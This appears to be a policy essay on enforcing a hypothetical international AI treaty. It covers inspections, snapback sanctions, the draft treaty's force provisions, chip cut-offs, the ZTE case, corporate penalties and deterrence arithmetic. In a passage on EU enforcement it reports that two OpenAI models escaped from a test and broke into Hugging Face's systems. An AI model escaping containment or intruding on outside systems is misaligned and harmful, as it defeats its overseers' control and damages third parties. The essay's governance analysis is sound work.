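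On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after its finding of non-compliance. At a Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant his inspectors immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China opposed the referral. In November Iran told the agency that it wouldn't discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. Inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

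Defenders of the strikes can reasonably answer that Iran might have built a bomb without them. Nobody can test that claim, partly because the strikes ended the inspections that might have settled it. Bombing destroys buildings but makes the surviving material harder to find. This is a problem for an AI treaty too, because the most important material in AI is a file, which can be copied and hidden.

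### Snapback

The 2015 deal with Iran contained a way round the Security Council veto. Any country in the deal could complain to the Council of a serious breach. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them off. Under this rule, known as snapback, a permanent member could use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to stop them.

Britain, France and Germany complained to the UN Security Council on 28 August 2025 that Iran was violating the 2015 nuclear deal. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep UN sanctions on Iran lifted, so the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise the result.

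Snapback restored an arms embargo, asset freezes and a legal ban on enrichment against the wishes of two permanent members of the Security Council, but it didn't restore inspectors' access. In Cairo on 9 September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on steps towards new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the IAEA's board demanded that it account for its uranium. A country already under heavy American sanctions also has less to fear from UN sanctions, particularly if its largest trading partner ignores them.

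A new AI treaty would have no old sanctions to suspend. Its members could agree on a package of sanctions when they sign and suspend it at once, but the permanent members of the Security Council would have to accept this in advance. The treaty's members could also avoid the Council by applying the same idea to chips. Each member's right to buy AI chips could lapse every 90 days unless the inspectorate certified that it had access to the sites it wanted to see. A state that obstructed inspectors would then lose its supply without a vote to penalise it.

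### What the AI draft allows

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets any member raise a concern about another. If the answer doesn't resolve the concern, the council can investigate and rule. After finding a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. The article sets no voting rule for these decisions. But elsewhere the draft lets any council member veto the technical body's decisions and block a challenge inspection, so the United States and China would probably expect to be able to stop a ruling against themselves.

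Making a violator surrender hardware is the most useful idea on the list. The IAEA's statute provides a precedent, since it lets the board ask a violator to return equipment the agency supplied. The penalty suits AI even better, because chips are expensive, easy to count and needed to commit another violation. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so the 20,000 in the warehouse would have cost about $625 million.

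Article XII covers force. A member may act if it has "credible evidence" that any state or group, inside the treaty or outside it, is breaking the ban in order to build superintelligence, or is about to. Members can sabotage the project by computer, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft sets some limits:

- The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, come after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
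- The attacker has to publish its targets and the conditions for stopping, as soon as security permits.
- It may not use the action to change a government, take resources or annex land.
- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

Members also promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions. The council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a member that misused the article.

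Most arms-control treaties do not mention force. Scher and colleagues mention it explicitly because they regard the threat of force as central to the agreement, and they think a threat deters better when everyone understands it. They add that governments will act in self-defence whatever a treaty contains, so a text that mentions force can at least restrict it. Their argument is a serious one, because a government that has to guess what would trigger an attack may provoke one by mistake.

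The precedents cited for using force are less encouraging. One is the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, after which Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. Another is the June 2025 bombing of Iran. The third, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges, did less damage, but inspectors stayed in the country throughout. If enforcing an AI treaty ever required force, sabotage by computer would probably do the least harm to inspections.

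### Force and the UN Charter

The Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on Article 51 and argues that superintelligence could arrive too fast for a state to wait.

Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but a training run is several steps away from an attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The Arms Control Association likewise calls the June 2025 strikes on Iran illegal.

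Members of the AI treaty could argue that signing it amounted to consent to such attacks. That argument is doubtful, because the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty and a government could withdraw its consent as an attack began. The argument fails for countries that never joined, which the draft also claims the right to attack.

If the draft is right that the danger is human extinction, a rule that makes states wait for an armed attack would protect nobody. But each attacker would judge for itself whether the danger was that serious, on evidence that other governments might never see. In 2003 the United States and Britain were confident that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong. Requiring the council to rule before any attack would reduce the risk of a mistaken one. The draft's short deadlines should make that possible, and Scher and colleagues hope that members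 would wait for a ruling, but the text doesn't oblige them to.

### The risk of escalation

A nuclear-armed state whose data centres had just been blown up might break a promise not to retaliate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI makes states more likely to misjudge their rivals in this way. States cannot count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may both believe they would win a war. A cyberattack could also have weakened one of them without its knowledge.

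The debate over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction bears directly on Article XII. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this scheme, in which states would deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tried (AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*). Its defenders reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that superintelligence would create these tensions whether or not anyone adopted the scheme. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence and notes that China could stay competitive by stealing American models, which would give it less reason to attack.

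Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely such a threat is to work. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would mount attacks serious enough to delay the American project by six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that the threat works. They also imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down, which is the path to war. His estimates are guesses, but anyone who thinks the threat is likely to work should make a similar calculation for the case where it fails.

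Delaney also lists the lack of clear red lines as a weakness of deterrence, because a project can grow a little at a time. A treaty with inspectors and a fixed limit on computing would help. Everyone would know the limit, and a neutral body could report that a state had exceeded it.

But a strike may come too late. Bombing the warehouse halfway through a banned run would stop the run, at least until the company restarted it elsewhere from a saved copy. A strike a week after the run ended would destroy the chips but not the model, since the company could have copied the weights elsewhere in two minutes. The strike might still prevent the next violation, but so would taking the chips away.

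### Cutting off chips and trade

Several proposals would penalise states by restricting their access to markets, which needs no vote in the Security Council. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body certify whole countries, much as aviation authorities check how well other governments supervise their airlines. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. The body would judge a government's laws and supervision instead of each company's conduct, and each importing country would enforce the body's decisions at its own border.

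The plan would be hard to enforce at the border because a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car. It would probably work better for services sold directly by AI companies than for ordinary goods. It also leaves out military AI, so a secret government project could go ahead in a fully certified country.

Chips are easier to control because so few companies make the advanced ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict the most advanced chips to countries that join. This gives outsiders a strong reason to sign, but it does less to stop a member that buys its chips first and cheats afterwards. If suppliers cut off State B tomorrow, the warehouse could still do about 250 times the banned amount of training over the next year with its existing chips.

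Chips that need permission to run would remove that advantage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking a violator's computing licences or making chips switch themselves off when they reach a limit on total operations. A penalty could take effect within days, without anyone entering the country. But older chips like the warehouse's H100s have no such licence. A thief who stole the signing keys could also shut down hospitals and banks. Few governments would buy chips that a rival could switch off, unless using the keys required several countries to agree.

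A cut-off also loses force each time suppliers use it, because it gives the target a reason to build its own chip industry, and other countries that fear the same treatment may do so too. Suppliers should therefore keep the full cut-off for states that refuse to correct a violation, and state in advance what would end it. Syria knew what it had to do to recover its vote, whereas Iran has faced American demands that went well beyond inspections.

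### A violator with a veto, or with the chip factories

None of this works well against the United States or China. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from both referral and sanctions, and calls for AI rules that prevent this. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend measures.

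The treaty's own council could bar the accused state from voting. In the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, this would leave the accuser as the only judge. A larger council, with perhaps a dozen other countries that have large computing industries or make parts for chips, could at least produce a ruling that neither of those two members controlled. The council couldn't enforce the ruling, but the ruling would give other governments a common basis for acting.

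Trade gives those governments some power. No country makes advanced AI chips alone. American companies design most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest patterns. A violator that lost its foreign suppliers would find it hard to expand, although it would keep its existing chips. Both sides would be harmed. In October 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech industries need. Within weeks, Washington agreed to a truce in which both sides suspended some of their controls. That episode suggests that each power can hurt the other enough to make it respond, but that neither can sustain such restrictions for long.

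The remaining penalty is for the other side to stop complying too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement that relies on this penalty. States verify each other's AI chips, and a state that cheats can expect the others to stop verifying and complying as well. The United States did something similar in 2019, when it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia lost the benefit of American restraint, but everyone else who had felt safer under the treaty lost it too.

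A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone won't want to answer another state's secret AI project with its own, which makes its threat to do so less credible. Smaller penalties are easier to believe. The government could withhold inspection data from the violator, suspend visits by the violator's inspectors or freeze joint projects, and reverse each step when the violator opened the suspect site.

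Penalties against a great power will always be weak, so the best protection is probably to make cheating slow. If both countries' large clusters were under continuous monitoring, to gain much a violator would have to expel inspectors or build a second set of data centres. This would reduce what it could gain before its rival found out, and give the rival weeks or months to respond.

### State B on the ladder

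State B has no veto and buys its chips abroad, so penalties can work against it. Suppose the inspectors have found the model trained with five times the permitted computing, and the treaty sets the following timetable:

| Day | Step | What State B loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The inspectors report, and the chips go off under seal | About $1 million a day in rent for the chips |
| 5 | State B's explanation is due | Nothing more |
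| 7 | The council rules and orders State B to hand over the chips within 30 days | Hardware that cost about $625 million |
| 37 | If State B hasn't complied, the council suspends its vote and members stop selling it chips | Its say in the treaty, and its AI industry's growth |
| 67 | Members restrict other trade and refer the case to the Security Council | Export income, and possibly access to foreign banks |

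The seal on day 0 matters most because, without it, the warehouse could be used for about 25 times the banned amount of training before the deadline on day 37. If the council later cleared State B, the treaty should provide compensation for the lost rent.

State B's best choice depends on who ordered the run. If the company acted alone, the government loses little by handing over the chips and prosecuting the managers, and the case could end by day 37. If the government ordered it, losing a vote will hardly matter, as it hardly mattered to Assad. The chip cut-off would then put the most pressure on State B, if the main suppliers took part and State B's neighbours didn't resell chips to it.

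If State B had refused entry, the council could skip the explanation and stop chip sales at once, then lift the ban when the inspectors got in. In the unresolved case, it should only keep the disputed chips sealed and ask State D to obtain its customer's keys.

Force would be disproportionate in all these cases. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, the same as the model in the warehouse. Even under Article XII, State A would need credible evidence that the company was trying to build superintelligence, and a model trained with that much compute is not such evidence.

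## Penalising companies and the people who run them

Suspending State B's vote might not trouble the managers who ordered the banned run at the warehouse. Their company may have a rich parent abroad, and they may be able to start again in another country. A treaty therefore also needs penalties for companies and individuals.

International bodies rarely fine companies directly, because treaties bind only the governments that sign them and the bodies have no courts or bailiffs to collect the money. One exception is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters and can fine mining companies because they must first sign a contract with it. Another is the European Commission, because EU members have given it power over companies. It alone enforces the EU's rules on AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates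 AI Incident Reporting*.

An AI treaty could copy the seabed arrangement by requiring companies to sign a contract with the inspectorate before they train a large model. But the warehouse's operator would not have signed one, because it kept its training run secret.

Governments usually have to impose the penalties. The company's home state has the most power, since it can arrest managers and seize machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make banned activities a crime on its territory and to apply that law to its citizens abroad. In Britain, the maximum sentence for these crimes is life in prison. But a home state that ordered the violation, or profits from it, may do nothing.

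Other states can penalise the company where it sells its services or holds money, or restrict what its suppliers can sell it. *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026) explains that American export law covers some goods made abroad with US technology, even if neither the maker nor the buyer is American. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 companies make each type of export-controlled nuclear equipment. A few governments could therefore cut off the chip supply of an AI company almost anywhere.

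### Eight penalties and who can impose them

Any state can fine a company that has assets within its reach. A fine is easy to adjust and to refund after a mistake, but a rich company may treat it as a business expense. A fine also leaves the company with its chips and model.

A government that licenses AI development can withdraw a company's permission to train models or offer them to the public. This hurts a company with a lawful business to protect but does little to one that never applied for a licence, unless that company also needs a licence to buy electricity or chips.

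The United States came close to withdrawing such permission in June 2026, when it applied export restrictions to models made by the American company Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that export officials should restrict a model only after the government's AI testing centre has made a written finding. It also warns that companies may stop sharing safety information if doing so could lead to a penalty. An article in War on the Rocks proposes that such orders lapse if officials miss their deadlines, and the Cato Institute points to doubts that export law was meant to cover AI models. A treaty's members could avoid much of this dispute by passing a law specifically for withdrawing permission before they need to use it.

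Only the state that controls the territory where hardware is located can seize it, usually with a court order. In December 2025, US prosecutors announced that they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from a smuggling network. Seizure can hurt outsiders, such as a bank that lent money against the chips or another company that owns them. The law should protect lenders and owners only if they checked what the borrower was doing, which would give them a reason to check.

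A court or regulator can order a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures. Inspectors can't prove that no copy survives, but a company that has to hide its model will struggle to sell it. The order would be more effective if a named manager had to swear that every copy was gone and could go to prison for lying.

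Governments can also forbid firms under their control to sell chips to the company or rent it computing power. A company that owns its chips can keep using them for years after a chip ban, but a cloud provider can cut off rented computing power within minutes.

States where the company sells can exclude it from their markets. This puts a lot of pressure on a company that depends on foreign customers, and almost none on one that uses its model only internally or works for its own government.

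A court can appoint an outside monitor, or a regulator can require one in a settlement. The monitor works inside the company for several years, at the company's expense, and reports on its conduct. A monitor is useful only if the authority that receives the reports is willing to act on them.

Finally, a state can prosecute managers. A prison sentence falls on the manager personally, whereas shareholders may end up paying a company's fine. Prosecutors usually have to prove what each person knew, which can be difficult because senior people may leave the incriminating decisions to juniors. Requiring the chief executive to certify each year that the company had done no unmonitored training above the limit would make this easier, because a false certificate would identify who was responsible. The law should also protect employees who come forward early, or the people who know most will keep quiet.

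### ZTE, 2017–18

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, spent years secretly building networks in Iran with American equipment, in breach of a US embargo. It also shipped equipment to North Korea and destroyed records to hide its actions. In March 2017 it accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, a record for such a case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). It paid $892 million. The US government suspended the rest, along with a seven-year ban on dealing in American exports, provided ZTE kept to the settlement.

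ZTE had told the US government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, the employees involved. In March 2018 it admitted making false statements about this in two letters, which concerned 39 employees. It had paid many of those employees bonuses instead of punishing them. On 15 April the US Commerce Department activated the ban.

The ban covered even ordinary off-the-shelf parts and software, as the law firm Wiley explained in *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of ZTE's components, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass, according to JD Supra. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE announced that its "major operating activities" had ceased but that it still had enough cash, in a statement quoted in *China's ZTE stops major operations following US export ban* (Chan, 2018).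 Customers could no longer buy products from ZTE's website, according to CGTN's *ZTE business operations 'have ceased' after US denial order*.

Four days later Donald Trump tweeted that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business, because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. On 7 June the company signed a new deal, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*. The main terms were:

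- ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million into an American bank account, which the US government can take if ZTE breaks the deal within ten years.
- It replaced its entire board and dismissed every manager at or above the rank of senior vice-president, all within 30 days.
- For ten years it has to pay for an outside compliance coordinator, chosen by the US government, and a staff of at least six. They can see any personnel, records or facilities relevant to export controls.
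- A new ten-year ban hangs over the company, and the US government can activate it after any violation.

The government lifted the original ban in mid-July, about three months after imposing it, once ZTE had deposited the $400 million. The Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) called the compliance measures the strictest ever imposed in such a case.

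### Why the cut-off worked and why it ended

ZTE paid the 2017 fine and kept trading, but money couldn't make up for the ban. The company couldn't sell phones without processors, and it couldn't redesign its products in a few weeks. The threat also grew every day, because the ban was due to last seven years and customers would have found other suppliers long before it ended.

The company's accounts are less clear about which penalty cost more. ZTE lost 6.98 billion yuan ($1.04 billion) in 2018, after a profit of 4.6 billion yuan the year before, and its workforce shrank by about 6,500, according to Caixin Global's *Clash With Washington Drove ZTE $1 Billion Into the Red Last Year* (2019). The South China Morning Post reported that the stoppage cost an estimated $3.1 billion, more than twice the $1.4 billion penalty, but also quoted an analyst who blamed the record annual loss mainly on the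 penalty. Both could be right if the larger figure counts lost sales instead of lost profit. ZTE's agreement to dismiss its whole leadership to end the ban is better evidence of the ban's power, since few companies would do that to avoid a fine.

Trump had several reasons to lift the ban. He described his change of mind as a personal favour to Xi, and China had demanded action on ZTE during trade talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018). American suppliers were also losing business. *Saving ZTE Isn't Just About Chinese Jobs* (Shen, 2018) reported that one of them, Oclaro, earned about a sixth of its revenue from ZTE. Senators from both parties tried to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the attempt in July as part of a bargain over a separate law on foreign investment.

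The favour did little to help the trade talks, which broke down, and by late July the United States had put tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods. The ban did make ZTE accept monitors and new managers, but whether the ban lasted depended on one president's negotiations. A treaty could reduce this problem by having several supplier states impose a cut-off together and publish in advance what the company must do to end it.

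In the settlement, ZTE agreed to let American officials carry out checks in China on where controlled goods had gone, outside the usual understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries. A company that can't survive without foreign parts may accept checks that its government would normally control. But the settlement lets ZTE withhold Chinese state secrets. ZTE has to describe each document it withholds and ask Beijing to release it, but Beijing can refuse. An AI company with military customers could use the same exception to hide a training run.

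### What the monitors achieved

ZTE had two outside monitors, according to Compliance Week. A court appointed one under the 2017 guilty plea, and the Commerce Department chose the other, the coordinator, in 2018. After ZTE's false statements came to light, a judge extended the court monitor's term from 2020 to 2022.

It is hard to tell how much misconduct they prevented. In 2022 the judge held ZTE legally responsible for the conduct of a former research director accused of visa fraud. He took no further action because the company had already served the longest probation the law allowed, according to the International Business Times' *U.S. Judge Rules In Favor Of China's ZTE, Ending Probation*. A monitor has little influence over a company once the court has no further penalties to impose.

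The 2018 settlement left the US government with more options. Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) reported that American officials were investigating whether ZTE had paid bribes abroad and whether it had broken the settlement. The government could still restore the ban, and ZTE still bought chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD. The alleged bribery doesn't show that the coordinator failed, since the most recent alleged act dated from 2018 and the coordinator's job was to check exports.

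A monitor at an AI company would need a more technical staff and a different remit. It could watch how the company allocates its chips, which would reveal a secret run more directly than reading contracts would. ZTE's settlement bars it from hiring the coordinator or the coordinator's staff for five years after the order ends. Because an AI monitor's employees would learn valuable secrets, an AI treaty should extend that ban to the monitored company's competitors.

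### What current AI laws allow

The EU has the heaviest fines in force for developers of the most advanced models. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict access to the model (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market, according to a Chinese business news report (Yicai, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A higher maximum, of 7 per cent or €35 million, applies to banned uses of AI such as social scoring (Bureau of AI, *EU AI Act Fines*).

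California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | Maximum for a company | Maximum for a person |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | No prison term |
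| California's frontier AI law | $1 million per violation | No prison term |
| New York's frontier AI law | $1 million, then $3 million | No prison term |
| US export control law, criminal cases | $1 million per violation, besides civil fines and export bans | 20 years in prison |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | "Corporate death penalty" | 20 years in prison |

For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum EU fine is €600 million. California's maximum for a single violation is about one day's rental income from the warehouse's chips. None of the three AI laws in the table sets a limit on training like the fictional treaty's. They mostly penalise companies for failing to publish safety plans, manage risks or report incidents, so a company could train a model of any size and still comply with all three.

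EU enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). There was no sign of a fine by early December.

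The EU still depends on companies to reveal their own failures. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Yicai. Large fines for violations can make companies less willing to report them, so a law should punish concealed violations more heavily than those reported promptly.

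### The proposed ban on superintelligence

A bill announced in the US Congress on 23 September 2026 would go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. Companies that broke or tried to evade either measure would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the company. People could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that developers would also need federal approval before releasing advanced systems, and considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

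The bill would add personal liability, which current AI laws largely lack. Its sponsors compare the prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The threat of prison might deter AI researchers particularly well, because they are well paid, can easily find other jobs and have a lot to lose.

The definition of the crime is a weak point. As the sponsors summarise it, it covers any system that matches human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors could argue that this includes models already on sale, while a defendant could argue that no model qualifies. A court could much more easily settle whether someone exceeded 10^24 operations.

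Dissolving a company is also hard to undo. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a criminal conviction in 2002, and little of it remained when the Supreme Court overturned the verdict three years later. An AI company's chips and model weights would outlast it, and its creditors would want to sell them. The bill's sponsors want the new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a treaty should also require the state to take control of the chips and weights before the company closes.

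The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on the development and release of frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such constraints would affect companies, which do most of the development. An audit can find a violation, but penalising the company would still require a national law, or a contract like the seabed authority's, that named who could punish a failed audit.

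### How companies escape

A company that expects a penalty can quickly move its weights and managers, but not its chips, so a government should secure the chips first. It should also make the penalty apply to whoever buys the business. ZTE's settlement binds anyone who buys the company or most of its assets, and requires ZTE to write the obligations into any contract to sell a division that handles controlled goods. Without such a clause, the warehouse's operator could sell its chips and model to a new company with the same owners and a clean record.

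Shell companies let culprits hide behind a separate legal name. In the American case against Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, an engineer testified that he had worked for Huawei on projects for the Iranian government while formally employed by a firm called Skycom. Prosecutors described Skycom as a thinly veiled subsidiary that Huawei used to evade sanctions (Law360's *Skycom Engineer Says Huawei Was His Real Boss In Iran*). A jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on 24 November 2026 of violating sanctions, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The verdict came almost eight years after prosecutors announced the first charges. Members of an AI treaty can't wait that long, so they should require the ultimate owner of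 every large cluster to be registered and hold that owner responsible for how the chips are used.

Governments also protect companies they consider important. In December 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. Days later China detained two Canadians. All three went home in September 2021, after Meng made a deal with American prosecutors to avoid a conviction. Western governments also protect their companies, though usually by other means. When the EU fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened trade retaliation.

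The treaty's members could discourage such protection by agreeing to impose a company's penalty on any state that shields it. For example, if State B refused to prosecute the warehouse's managers, the council could treat the refusal as State B's own violation. This would work poorly against the United States or China, for the same reasons that other penalties would.

Penalties can hurt customers as much as the company. If a hospital relied on the operator's lawful AI services, an immediate shutdown could harm patients. Companies may also make themselves hard to punish by becoming essential. A court could reduce the damage by appointing an administrator to keep existing services running for a few months, on a small, monitored part of the cluster, while customers find another provider. The company should not keep the profits from that period.

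### The operator, its parent and its chip supplier

Suppose the inspectors have proved that the warehouse's operator trained a model with five times the permitted computing. A cloud company in State E owns the operator, and a distributor in State A sold it the chips. A reasonable set of penalties would be:

| Who | What they did | Penalty | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | Ran and hid the training | Loss of its chips and licence; deletion of the model | State B |
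| Managers who ordered or hid the run | Broke the law knowingly | Prosecution, and a ban on running AI companies | State B, or their state of nationality |
| The parent | Approved the run, or failed to supervise | A fine based on the whole group's turnover, an outside monitor and a suspended cut-off | State E and states where it sells |
| The distributor | Sold the chips without proper checks | A fine and closer checks on future sales | State A |

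The operator should lose the chips even if its managers didn't know about the treaty's limit, because taking them away also prevents another violation. The model is harder to deal with. State B should keep one sealed copy as evidence until any appeals end, and the operator's chief executive should swear that no other copies exist.

The parent has the most money and probably the most to lose. If emails show that it approved the run, State E should prosecute the people responsible. If it only failed to notice 20,000 chips working on an unreported model for a week, a fine and a monitor would be enough. The suspended cut-off should work like ZTE's. The parent could keep buying chips while it cooperated, but supplier states would stop sales if it lied to the monitor or moved the work to another subsidiary.

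The distributor's penalty depends on what it knew. A seller that checked the buyer's identity and registered the chips has done its job, even if the buyer later broke the law. A seller that ignored an obvious shell company should pay a fine, and one that helped to hide the buyer should face prosecution. Honest suppliers also need a reason to report mistakes. In June 2026 the German technology company Bosch paid $36 million to settle allegations that it improperly exported products to Huawei, and avoided prosecution because it cooperated, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Similar leniency could encourage a distributor to tell State A about a suspicious order before the chips reach the warehouse.

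## How large and how likely a penalty must be to deter

The warehouse operator would lose chips that cost $625 million. If it expected to earn $10 billion from a secret model, losing the chips would deter it only if it thought inspectors would almost certainly catch it. The penalty needed to deter a violator depends on the gain from cheating, the chance of punishment and what the violator keeps afterwards.

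### The break-even penalty

*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, treats crime as an ordinary decision. People break a rule if they expect to gain more that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Let G be the gain from cheating, F the penalty, and p the chance that inspectors catch the violator and members punish it. If detection also takes away the gain, then:

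expected profit from cheating = (1 – p) × G – p × F

Cheating stops paying when F is greater than G × (1 – p) ÷ p. Becker's offender keeps the gain even after a conviction, so the penalty has to exceed G ÷ p. For a gain of $10 billion, the two versions give:

| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed if the violator loses the gain | Penalty needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1.1 billion | $11.1 billion |
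| 50% | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| 25% | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $90 billion | $100 billion |

The two penalties always differ by $10 billion, so taking away the gain deters as much as adding $10 billion to the fine. A fine of $1.5 billion, slightly more than ZTE's 2018 penalty, deters only if the violator also loses the gain and the chance of punishment is above about 87 per cent. If the violator keeps the gain, that fine never deters, because even a company certain to pay it would still profit by $8.5 billion.

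An AI company that is caught may keep part of its gain, because inspectors can't prove that they have found every copy of a model. If the company could still earn $3 billion from a hidden copy, the penalty would have to be $3 billion higher.

Violators are less likely to be punished than detected. Suppose that monitoring flags 80 per cent of violators, inspectors find proof against 60 per cent of those flagged, the council rules against 80 per cent of those, and members impose the full penalty in 70 per cent of the cases that remain. Only about 27 per cent of violators would receive the full penalty, which would have to exceed $27 billion to deter them. If penalties followed automatically from a ruling, the share would rise to 38 per cent and the penalty needed would fall to about $16 billion.

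Delay also weakens a penalty. A company that values money 10 per cent less for each year of delay would count a fine due in eight years at less than half its face value. Eight years is roughly the time between the first charges and the verdict in the Huawei case.

### Raising the chance or raising the penalty

Becker reports that people with experience of the courts generally think the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the sentence. In his model, that is true only of offenders who enjoy risk. But if detection also removes the gain, it is true even of a violator who is indifferent to risk. Suppose the gain is $10 billion, the penalty is $45 billion and the chance of punishment is 10 per cent. Cheating then pays $4.5 billion on average. Doubling the penalty would make the violator break even on average, while doubling the chance of punishment would make it lose $1 billion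 on average.

Inspections cost money, however, while writing a harsher penalty into a treaty costs almost nothing. Becker showed that, if offenders cared only about the average punishment, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those enormously. One of his objections to this policy is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and a treaty council might do the same. With a 25 per cent chance of punishment, a $35 billion penalty would deter the violator in the example. If members doubled the penalty to $70 billion, and nervous governments then voted for it only a third as often, the chance would fall to about 8 per cent and the penalty would no longer deter the violator.

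To be deterred, a government or company also has to know that the chance of punishment has risen. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) tested whether people infer a higher chance of punishment from a harsher penalty. In an online experiment with 675 participants, one player in each group of three could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. That player knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another player secretly set between 25 and 85 per cent. If the player was caught, the money went back to the charity, as in the first version of the formula. With a penalty of 1,300 points, a player who took the money would lose points on average once the chance of detection passed 54 per cent.

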